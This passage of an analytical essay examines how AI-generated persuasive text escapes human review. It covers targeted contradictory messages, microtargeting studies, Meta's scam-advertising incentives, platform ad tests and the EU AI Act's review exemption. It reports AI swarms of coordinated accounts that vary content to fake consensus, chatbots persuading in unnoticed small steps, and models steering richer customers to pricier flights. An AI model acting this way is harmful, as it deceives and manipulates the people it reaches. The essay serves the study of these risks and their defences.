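A campaign can also mislead people by making contradictory promises to separate audiences. For example, a party might promise homeowners that it will block new housing and promise tenants that it will build more. A reviewer who reads only one of these messages sees an ordinary political promise. Someone would have to compare the two to notice the contradiction, and the homeowners and tenants have no occasion to do so because each group sees only its own message.

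Comparing messages takes far more work than reading them, because *n* messages form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand messages take a little over eight hours to read at 30 seconds each, but comparing all 499,500 pairs at the same speed would take more than 4,000 hours. A million messages form about 500 billion pairs. Software can greatly reduce the number of comparisons by picking out messages on the same subject, but only if the reviewer has all of the campaign's messages and knows who received which.

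Most of the evidence suggests that personal targeting makes generated text only slightly more persuasive. In the large British study of political conversations, using personal information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some messages to details such as the reader's age and politics. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others.

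*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, offers some evidence that targeting works. In short online debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage. However, both comparisons were with human debaters, and finding a significant advantage in only one of them does not establish that the personal facts made the difference. The study is therefore weaker evidence for targeting than it first appears.

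Targeting probably makes advertising more persuasive when an advertiser can test which message works for which group. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested a set of political advertisements in advance and then showed people the ones predicted to suit them. In the first of two studies, this was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternative strategies. Most of the advantage came from one of two policy issues, though, and using more than one personal characteristic did not help. To target this way, an advertiser needs several messages, which text generators supply almost for free, along with some test results and a simple way to divide the audience. A detailed psychological profile is not necessary.

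Targeting would make review harder even if it didn't make messages more persuasive. The invented party gains by making incompatible promises, and it would gain just as much if each promise were no more persuasive than a general one. The same applies to a shop that offers its clearest terms only to customers who seem likely to complain. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test, models recommended the expensive flight more often to richer customers. The researchers found this unfair treatment only by comparing many conversations.

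Persuasion can also be spread across several messages to the same person. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions let an AI system persuade in small steps that the user may not notice. A chatbot could mention a brand of vitamins on Monday, describe the risks of a deficiency on Wednesday and recommend a test kit on Friday. A reviewer who sampled one of these replies at random would have no reason to reject it.

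### Many accounts, one author

Coordinated accounts deceive readers about who is speaking. Suppose that ten strangers recommend the same plumber, that each is right 60% of the time, and that they formed their opinions independently. For a reader who starts out undecided, each recommendation multiplies the odds that the plumber is good by 1.5, so ten of them raise the probability to about 98%. If one person controls all ten accounts, there is only one opinion, and the probability is 60% at best. Each recommendation could be polite and make no false claims about the plumber's work, yet together they would make the reader almost certain on weak evidence.

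Language models have already made identical wording a less reliable clue to coordinated campaigns, and agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) could remove other clues. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe networks of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories. The accounts pursue a common goal across several platforms, vary their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions. The researchers see the main danger as a false consensus, in which people adopt an opinion because everyone around them already seems to hold it.

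The article is a warning from a group of experts and does not measure swarms in operation. The campaigns that AI companies have exposed so far were mostly cruder and reached few real readers. But the Iranian exile campaign cloned an activist's account, which shows that some of the necessary techniques already work on a small scale. It also shows why the accounts' behaviour matters more than any one message. A swarm account could post about football and local news for months before it mentioned an election, and a reviewer would have no grounds to remove those earlier posts.

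Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation that it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users in the fourth quarter, up from 4%. Facebook has more than 2 billion daily users, so this implies around 100 million fake accounts on a typical day. Most of them probably have nothing to do with politics, but an operator who needs a few hundred accounts can easily hide them among the rest.

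Linking accounts to each other requires information that is not in the text, such as when the accounts were active, who paid for them or which device they used. OpenAI identified the Rybar-linked user's posts as one campaign because it could see that a single prompt had produced all seven. A moderator at X would have seen only short political posts on six accounts.

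## Reviewers who gain from approval

A platform often has information that a moderator reading a single post lacks, such as who paid for an advertisement and how many users have complained about the buyer. But it also earns money from the advertisements it approves. A reviewer who gains from approving a text may recognise that it is misleading and still let it pass, but the people in most of the detection experiments gained nothing by letting a bad text through.

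### The advertiser

Advertisers who choose among suggested texts, as they do in Meta's tool for AdLlama, know their own products better than any outside reviewer. Whether they use that knowledge depends on what a false claim would cost them. Suppose a misleading text would bring a shop an extra $500 in profit, with a 5% chance of complaints and refunds costing $4,000. The expected cost is $200, so the shop gains by approving the text. If the shop would also lose $400 of future business from disappointed customers, it does better by rejecting the text. A seller who plans to disappear next month has no future business to lose, so they still gain by approving it.

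Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, faced this choice himself when he tested Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes for a 2025 investigation, available from The Pulitzer Prizes. In his test advertisements, he asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's software suggested ten variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta encouraged him to authorise all ten so that its software could test them and spend his money on the best performers.

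Horwitz declined, partly because Reuters does not allow its reporters to make false statements, but a fraudster using the same tool would have had no reason to refuse.

### The platform

Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham based most of the investigation on internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year.

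This evidence concerns automated enforcement and the incentives behind it, not AI-written copy specifically. The documents do not show how many of the advertisements a language model wrote, and Meta would have had the same conflict of interest if people had written them all. A platform that reviews AI-generated advertisements also has that conflict.

Before each auction for advertising space, Meta's software estimated the probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta banned advertisers only if that probability was at least 95%. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could still advertise, but had to pay more to win an auction.

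Raising any such threshold reduces wrongful bans but lets more fraud through. Suppose software scores 1,000 suspicious advertisers, with 100 at 97%, 200 at 80%, 200 at 60% and 500 at 20%. If the scores are accurate, so that 80 of every 100 advertisers scored at 80% are fraudsters, the group contains 477 fraudsters.

| Score needed for a ban | Fraudsters banned | Fraudsters missed | Honest advertisers banned |
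|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 380 | 3 |
| 75% | 257 | 220 | 43 |
| 50% | 377 | 100 | 123 |

At 95%, the platform bans almost no honest advertisers but misses four-fifths of the fraudsters. The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If banning an honest advertiser costs *C* and leaving a fraudster active costs *H*, a ban does more good than harm when the probability of fraud is above

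C / (C + H)

Requiring a 95% probability of fraud before a ban is right only if a wrongful ban costs 19 times as much as a missed fraudster. If a wrongful ban costs $2,000 and a fraudster would take $8,000 from users, the threshold should be 20%. But a platform that does not have to repay the victims can ignore most of their losses, and it also loses the fraudster's payments when it bans them.

A high threshold for a permanent ban would be easier to defend if Meta had held doubtful advertisements until someone had checked them. Instead, Meta accepted higher payments from advertisers because it thought they were probably fraudsters. The higher charges made suspected fraudsters' business less profitable, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that the policy was more than a way to make money.

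According to the documents, Meta was also more lenient with customers who spent more. It blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could get more than 500 strikes and stay open.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. This limit included revenue from honest advertisers blocked by mistake. The higher-risk scam advertisements brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If Meta had lost all the revenue from each one it removed, the team would have reached the limit after removing about 4% of them, measured by revenue. The real figure would have been higher, because other advertisers would have bought some of the space. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was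 not a hard limit.

Human review sometimes protected suspected scammers. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. When software flagged an advertisement bought through one of them, Meta kept showing it until an employee reviewed it. That review could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

Horwitz bought his advertisements through resellers with access to such accounts, and the advertisements appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people. In an earlier test without an agency's protection, Meta's software had shut down his advertising immediately. A company can truthfully say that people review suspicious advertisements whether it requires their approval to publish an advertisement or to remove one. But when reviewers are busy, a suspicious advertisement stays unpublished under the first rule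 and keeps running under the second.

Meta's own brief campaign against fraud is the strongest evidence that it could have stopped more. In 2024, about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

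### Meta's reply and what has happened since

Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

The 58% fall in reports probably reflects some real improvement, but the number of reports also depends on whether people recognise a scam and think it worth reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who had messaged users, which would discourage people from reporting again.

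Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta has since expanded its verification of advertisers and removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in a year. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue the company over such advertising, after Santa Clara County in California filed a similar suit. Rhode Island wants civil penalties, repayment to consumers and the surrender of Meta's gains. Meta calls the suit unfounded.

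Rhode Island's complaint against Meta alleges that the company helped create and refine fraudulent advertisements as well as distribute them (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). That allegation could matter because Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for content that other people provide. Meta has invoked this law against a suit over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

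Meta has already won some cases. In June, a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed two proposed class actions claiming that Meta's AI tools had enabled schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million. The judge found that federal securities law barred the claims, which is unrelated to how well Meta reviewed the advertisements.

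The largest potential penalty is in Europe. If the European Commission confirms its preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. Meta rejects the finding.

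### The propagandist

An advertiser or a platform has some reasons to reject a deceptive text, even if it has stronger reasons to approve it. Propagandists reject only the drafts that fail to make the intended point, as did the person who discarded two of GPT-3's articles.

A propagandist can gain substantially by choosing among several drafts. Suppose a model writes ten drafts whose effects on readers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will be about 3 points more persuasive than a typical draft, although the propagandist would need some way to identify it.

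Only a reviewer who does not share the propagandist's aim can be expected to stop the text. For a paid advertisement, that reviewer is usually the platform.

### Submitting prohibited advertisements as a test

Campaign groups test platforms by submitting advertisements that clearly break the rules and cancelling them before anyone sees them. The advertisements in Global Witness' *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms’ ability* (2024) contained false instructions for Irish voters, such as to vote by text message. Newsday reported on the group's American test later that year. Ekō submitted hate speech before Germany's 2025 election, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta, X Approve Hate Speech on Platforms During German Elections*. The newest test, in Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), included false claims of election fraud and calls for a military takeover.

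| Test | Platform | Prohibited ads submitted | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, Ireland, 2024 | TikTok | 16 | 16 |
| Global Witness, Ireland, 2024 | YouTube | 16 | 2 |
| Global Witness, Ireland, 2024 | X | 16 | 0 |
| Global Witness, United States, 2024 | TikTok | 8 | 4 |
| Ekō, Germany, 2025 | Meta | 10 | 5 |
| Amnesty International, Brazil, 2026 | Facebook | 14 | 8 |

TikTok said its software had correctly identified all 16 Irish advertisements as violations, but a human moderator had then approved them by mistake. The company retrained the moderator. If this account is right, TikTok would have done better without the human review, and the 16 approvals were not independent failures, because one moderator made them all.

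In Brazil, Facebook held back the other six advertisements because they appeared to be political and the account had not confirmed its identity. It held back a neutral election advertisement for the same reason, so the test provides no evidence that Facebook recognised any of the 14 as false. Meta had not responded to Amnesty International by the time the results were published.

Meta dismissed an earlier test, described in Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*, as based on a very small, unrepresentative sample. Eight approvals out of 14 can't be used to estimate the share of all false political advertisements that Facebook lets through, but even a small test can rule out very good performance on advertisements like these. If Facebook caught 95% of them and judged each one independently, the chance that it would approve eight or more out of 14 would be less than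 one in a million.

A better objection is that the tests stop too early. In a reply quoted in Global Witness' *Irish government must hold Big Tech to account*, Meta said that it also checks advertisements after they go live. TikTok told reporters that the four American advertisements had passed only its first stage of moderation (Fortune, 2024). Campaigners cannot test the later checks without exposing the public to the advertisements. Horwitz's advertisements ran on Facebook and Instagram for a week, though his agency accounts may have protected them.

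Results also differ by country. Global Witness found that TikTok and YouTube passed a test in Britain, but YouTube approved every advertisement in a test before India's 2024 election. Platforms may work harder where they fear regulators. In October 2024, Meta's executives planned to focus on scams in countries where they expected regulators to act soon. Differences in language or in the advertisements could also explain the results, and the tests cannot show whether revenue influenced any decision.

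### What would change the incentives

Liability can make a wrong approval cost more than it earns. Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, far less than the $7 billion a year the higher-risk ones brought in. But in 2024, Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply.

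Taiwan's government reported that investment scam advertisements then fell by 96%. The government had also introduced scanning software and a way for citizens to report fraud, so verification may not explain the whole drop. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, Meta found that scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%. It also found that its software showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, so liability in one country can move some of the harm elsewhere.

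Heavy penalties also give platforms a reason to ban too many people. In the example above, lowering the threshold from 95% to 50% would stop another 280 fraudsters but also ban another 120 honest advertisers. Checking a suspected advertiser's identity is milder than banning them. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If a fraudster would take $1,000 from users, a $20 check that stopped only 29% of fraudsters would be worth its cost if the probability of fraud was above about 7%.

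Independent reviewers could reject advertisements without worrying about lost sales. In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month. They proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of that, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of growth would not object. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

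Independent reviewers achieve little without the power to act on their findings. Meta hired an outside consultancy, Propellerfish, to study its Chinese advertising business, and the consultants warned that Meta's own behaviour and policies were encouraging corruption. The company largely ignored the findings, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work on business integrity, told Lazarus that a platform could measure how often each agency's advertisements break the rules and drop agencies that stay above a set limit. If the platform fixed the limit in advance, managers would have less opportunity to make an exception for a profitable agency.

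Published error rates for both missed fraud and false alarms would let outsiders judge whether such measures worked, but someone outside the company should choose the sample used to calculate them. When Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public Ad Library for scams, Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. They wrote that they wanted such material to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually they went four days without finding any scams. Stone pointed out that the deletions also protected users by removing the scams from Meta's platforms. But the searches no longer gave regulators a fair picture of how much fraud remained. Meta's staff could not have prepared this way for a random sample of the advertisements people had seen, because they would not have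 known which ones the auditors would examine.

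## When the law accepts human review as a safeguard

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required publishers to label some AI-generated text. They can leave out the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. The Act does not require companies to measure how much deceptive text their reviewers miss, although a random sample can show this.

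### Which text needs a label

Organisations and professionals that use an AI system, which the law calls "deployers", must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes or to platforms that only carry other people's text. A large company that fails to disclose AI use when required risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

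The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (20 July 2026) broadly define what counts as text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A text is published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a storm warning on social media and a lifestyle article comparing how diets affect a disease. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

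The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the duty in Article 50(4) does not depend on them. The European Commission (2026) stated in an accompanying communication that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready.

Human review removes the labelling requirement only for text. If an advertiser publishes an AI-generated video of a satisfied customer whom viewers would take for a real person, it must disclose that the video is AI-generated, even if people approved it before publication.

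### What counts as review

The Commission sets a fairly demanding standard. Human review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who can in practice approve, change or reject the text for substantive reasons, including the accuracy of the facts and the reliability of the sources. Correcting the spelling, running an automated check or having a written editorial policy is not enough, nor is "cursory editorial approval" by someone who has not engaged with the content.

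The Commission's examples show where it draws the line.

| AI-generated or AI-altered text | What people did | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | The editor-in-chief exercised control, and the publisher took responsibility | No |
| Translation of an article written by a person | Someone reviewed the translation | No |
| Listed company's sustainability report | Staff in a relevant role, such as compliance, reviewed it | No |
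| Public safety warning | An official approved it, and the agency took responsibility | No |
| Website's articles on EU policy | Nobody deliberately reviewed them | Yes |
| Articles that another AI system reviewed and edited | An editor made a superficial grammar check | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change | No competent person reviewed it | Yes |

Auditing a sample of texts would not meet this standard for the texts left out. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each text would struggle to meet it, since looking up a single fact can take longer.

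A publisher loses the exemption if AI software makes a substantive change to a text after an editor has approved it, because the result counts as AI-generated again. A newspaper that lets software write a new summary of an approved article must therefore either have someone check the summary or label it as AI-generated. This rule is stricter than the usual practice in advertising, where software may recombine or rewrite approved text to attract more clicks.

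But the standard describes how reviewers should work without setting a minimum share of errors they must catch. A publisher whose reviewers check facts conscientiously qualifies for the exemption even if they miss half of the errors.

A person, an editorial board or a company can hold editorial responsibility, which here includes responsibility for the review. The Commission says readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

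### What publishers have to record

Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, to help companies follow Article 50. The European Commission has confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply, and counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Companies that have not signed must show their compliance another way.

Media companies that already work under editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and organisational measures they have set aside for review. However, they do not have to record that anyone reviewed a particular text, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

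This saves small publishers a lot of paperwork, but it makes false claims of review harder to disprove. An authority could at least compare a publisher's staff with its output. If a website published 300 articles a day and listed two full-time reviewers, the reviewers would have about three minutes for each article. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not show which articles they had skipped.

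### Whether advertising falls under the rule

The Commission excludes text in a company's advertisements and product descriptions from the labelling duty in Article 50(4), as long as the text makes no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The watch case pitch with the invented silicone and the text offering free shipping for pianos would therefore have needed neither a label nor a human review under that article.

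An advertisement that makes a health claim loses this clear exclusion, but the rule applies only if the advertiser published the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A long article about the causes of asthma, published by a company that sells air purifiers, probably meets that test. It is much less clear whether "helps you sleep" in a pillow advertisement does, and the courts may have to decide.

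A sales chatbot's reply is not published, because only one customer sees it. Article 50(1) instead requires the chatbot's provider to ensure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That disclosure would not have helped the people in the book experiment, who needed to know which books were sponsored.

### Three publishers

Suppose a regional newspaper has a model draft a report on a council's decision to close a library. An editor checks the draft against the council's minutes, corrects the figure for expected savings and approves it. The newspaper takes legal responsibility for what it prints, so it can publish the report without labelling it as AI-generated. If the editor had only changed the punctuation, the newspaper would have had to label the report. Readers cannot tell which kind of review took place unless the newspaper is honest about what its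 editor did.

A company that sells magnesium tablets publishes an AI-written guide to magnesium and sleep. The guide is probably health information for the public, so Article 50(4) requires the company to label it or have it reviewed. The reviewer has to understand the subject and check the claims, so a marketing manager who checks only the tone does not meet the standard. The reviewer does not have to be independent and can be an employee, even though the company profits from a favourable guide. If the company had commissioned the guide from an agency, without deciding whether or how to use AI, the duty would fall on the agency.

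A foreign government could run a propaganda site that has a real editor with a published address. The editor has a knowledgeable colleague check every AI-written article and publishes only true stories, all of them about strikes, power cuts and corruption in one EU country. The site appears to meet both conditions and needs no label, but it can still give readers a false impression of the country and hide who pays for the site.

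The rule is stricter for a site that invents stories, since a person who had really checked the facts would have rejected them. An invented editor cannot hold legal responsibility either. Publishers outside the EU must also comply if they intend their text for readers there, though an authority may have trouble collecting fines from them. The authority would also have to discover the deception first. A label would achieve little against this kind of propaganda, because it would tell readers that AI had written the article but not that a foreign government had paid for it.

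### The case for the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can argue that accountability protects readers better than a label does. A label shows where a text came from but not whether it is accurate, whereas a publisher with legal responsibility has to answer for a false accusation in court. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to review text. If they had to label reviewed and unreviewed text alike, they would gain nothing under this rule by paying a fact-checker.

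Press freedom is also a concern. If officials could demand proof of how an editor had handled each article, a hostile government could use that power to harass critical newspapers. ENPA, which represents European newspaper publishers, accepts that media produced by AI without human oversight should not get special protection under the European Media Freedom Act. But it argues that a publication should not lose protection for using AI if it publishes everything under editorial responsibility.

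Labels can mislead readers too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which people trusted articles less when the articles had an AI label, even though they considered them accurate and fair. Researchers who found a similar reaction to headlines attributed it to readers' assumption that nobody had supervised the AI. That assumption would be wrong if an editor had carefully checked the text.

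### The case against it

Readers' distrust of labels also gives publishers a reason to claim a review that never took place, and perhaps a reason to keep quiet about a real one. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses an experiment with 34 news readers in which detailed notices that mentioned human oversight and editorial accountability reduced trust, but one-line notices did not. The experiment was small, but if the result holds more widely, a newspaper that explains its review process could be trusted less than one that says nothing.

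The exemption also means that many readers don't get information they want. According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), they want to know about the use of AI even if a person has reviewed the text. Some readers in Prajod's account suggested a notice that people could open for more detail, which would inform those who care without showing everyone a warning.

Claiming human review can also make a publisher's content harder for platforms to restrict. Under Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act, media companies can declare that they are editorially independent and do not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* that this declaration gives their content extra protection when a very large platform wants to restrict it for breaking the platform's own rules. The platform normally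 has to give its reasons first and allow the publisher 24 hours to reply. A propaganda site could benefit from the extra day of circulation, but it would also have to lie about its independence.

### What newspapers disclose and what their editors miss

The best evidence of how newspapers behave without a labelling law comes from the United States. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a commercial AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). The detector flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

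The team then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven of the authors had disclosed using AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had none that the researchers could find. This suggests that few newspapers would label AI-generated text voluntarily.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the others. Typical errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

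Small newspapers use AI most and may also have the fewest editors, which could explain some of this difference. The results also depend on the detector, and people from the company that makes it helped write the paper. But false alarms seem rare, since the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release. The 41% shows that many errors got past whatever checks these newspapers made, but it is not the error rate of careful review, because Russell and colleagues did not know how thoroughly anyone had reviewed each article.

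Publishers with more resources also miss invented quotations. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that The New York Times attributed words from an AI summary of Pierre Poilievre's views to the Canadian opposition leader himself. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, writes that his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. It still contained 26 faulty quotations. Editors can improve the text around an invented quotation without looking up its source. These cases support the Commission's decision to make fact-checking a minimum requirement, though they do not show how often review fails.

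Some publishers produce text too quickly for much checking. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*, Waugh (2026) describes a business news site where one person writes most of the articles, apparently with a lot of help from AI. At 50 articles in an eight-hour day, a reporter has less than ten minutes to produce and check each one. Work at that speed probably couldn't meet the Commission's standard unless someone else checks the facts.

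A name above an article does not prove that a person wrote or read it. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes AI-generated "journalists" with human names, such as a Quebec correspondent called Geneviève Tremblay. *Argonaut*, one of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues examined, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles attributed to invented reporters. Tobitt reports that the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match. European authorities will therefore have to check that the person or company named as responsible for a publication exists.

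It is too early to know how well publishers comply with Article 50(4). *Who has to say it was AI?* describes an ongoing study of how European news organisations interpret the rule and what they say they do in their newsrooms.

### Laws that apply even after review

Human review can remove the duty to label a text, but it does not make a deceptive or manipulative text lawful. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously distort people's behaviour. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Neither ban has an exemption for human review. Both have applied since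 February 2025, and violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The requirement of significant harm leaves out most manipulation by advertisers. A chatbot that steers someone towards a sponsored novel almost certainly does not meet it. One that uses manipulative techniques to steer a customer in debt towards a predatory lender might meet it. The Act's introductory text also states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

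EU consumer law covers deception of a more ordinary kind. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product, by what they say or leave out. The magnesium company could have its guide reviewed, publish it without a label and still break this law if the guide misled buyers about the tablets.

American law takes a similar approach. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decision. The agency does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. A false offer of free shipping is therefore unlawful whether or not anyone reviewed it.

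Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Human review can help them comply, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence and stop the advertisement if there is none. But approval can count against a company. Under some FTC rules, including the one on fake reviews, a court can impose civil penalties if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. A reviewer's note that a testimonial looked invented would be strong evidence that the company knew or should have known.

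These laws are usually enforced only after people have seen the advertisement, and the penalties can be weak. For a first offence that breaks no specific rule, the FTC often obtains only an order to stop. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual practice of going directly to court to recover consumers' money. The FTC Act applies only to commerce, so it does not cover a propaganda site that sells nothing, and the US Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false.

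## Controls that can support or replace review of every text

Companies need a way to find one misleading text among a million, which laws against deception do not provide. If reviewers cannot read everything carefully, the company can have them concentrate on the riskiest texts, give some of the work to software, or check who is publishing instead of what they write. Other controls apply only after a text is published.

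### Review by risk

Reviewers who must read every text have only a few seconds for each, whether it is a line about birthday gifts or a claim about cancer. Under risk-based review, people read every text about health, finance or politics, and software screens the rest. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division of labour in content moderation, where models handle easy cases quickly and human experts decide the hard ones with a model's reasoning available to them.

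Suppose a company generates 100,000 texts a month and has 500 hours of reviewers' time. Of these texts, 5,000 concern health, finance or politics, and 5% of those are misleading, compared with 2% of the rest. If reviewers read everything, they have 18 seconds per text and might catch 40% of the misleading ones. If they spend five minutes on each of the 5,000 high-risk texts, they use 417 hours and might catch 80% of the misleading ones in that group. Software screens the other 95,000 and might catch 30% of the misleading ones there. The remaining 83 hours are enough to audit 1,000 of the texts that the software passed.

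| Misleading texts published | People read everything | Review by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health, finance and politics | 150 of 250 | 50 of 250 |
| Everything else | 1,140 of 1,900 | 1,330 of 1,900 |
| Total | 1,290 | 1,380 |

Review by risk lets through 100 fewer misleading high-risk texts but more misleading texts in total, and the audit would remove only about a dozen of them. With these invented rates, review by risk is the better plan if a misleading high-risk text does more than 1.9 times as much harm as any other misleading text.

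The plan needs no extra reviewers, but it depends on the software sorting the texts correctly. If the software misses a fifth of the high-risk texts, 75 misleading ones get through instead of 50. Such errors are likely, since Meta's software classified identical versions of one Hungarian video differently.

It is also risky to let software decide what human reviewers can skip. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe a company where models and people both check AI-generated video advertisements. In 88 reviews, people found a problem in the script, such as an unsupported claim. If the company had asked reviewers about the script only when the model found something wrong, it would not have asked them in 60 of those 88 reviews.

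Liu and colleagues at Amazon tested several ways of choosing which advertisements people should read to improve an automated checker. Choosing the advertisements the checker was least certain about gave the highest overall accuracy, but the resulting checker wrongly approved text in 17.8% of cases, compared with 14.4% when people had read a random sample. The difference is small and may not hold elsewhere, but a plausible reason for it is that a checker gives no sign of uncertainty about a fault it does not recognise. A company that chooses texts for review by risk therefore still needs to review a random sample.

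### Language models as reviewers

A language model does not get tired. Liu and colleagues found that their automated checker cost 1/200 as much as human reviewers and worked 42 times faster. How well such checkers agree with people depends heavily on the task.

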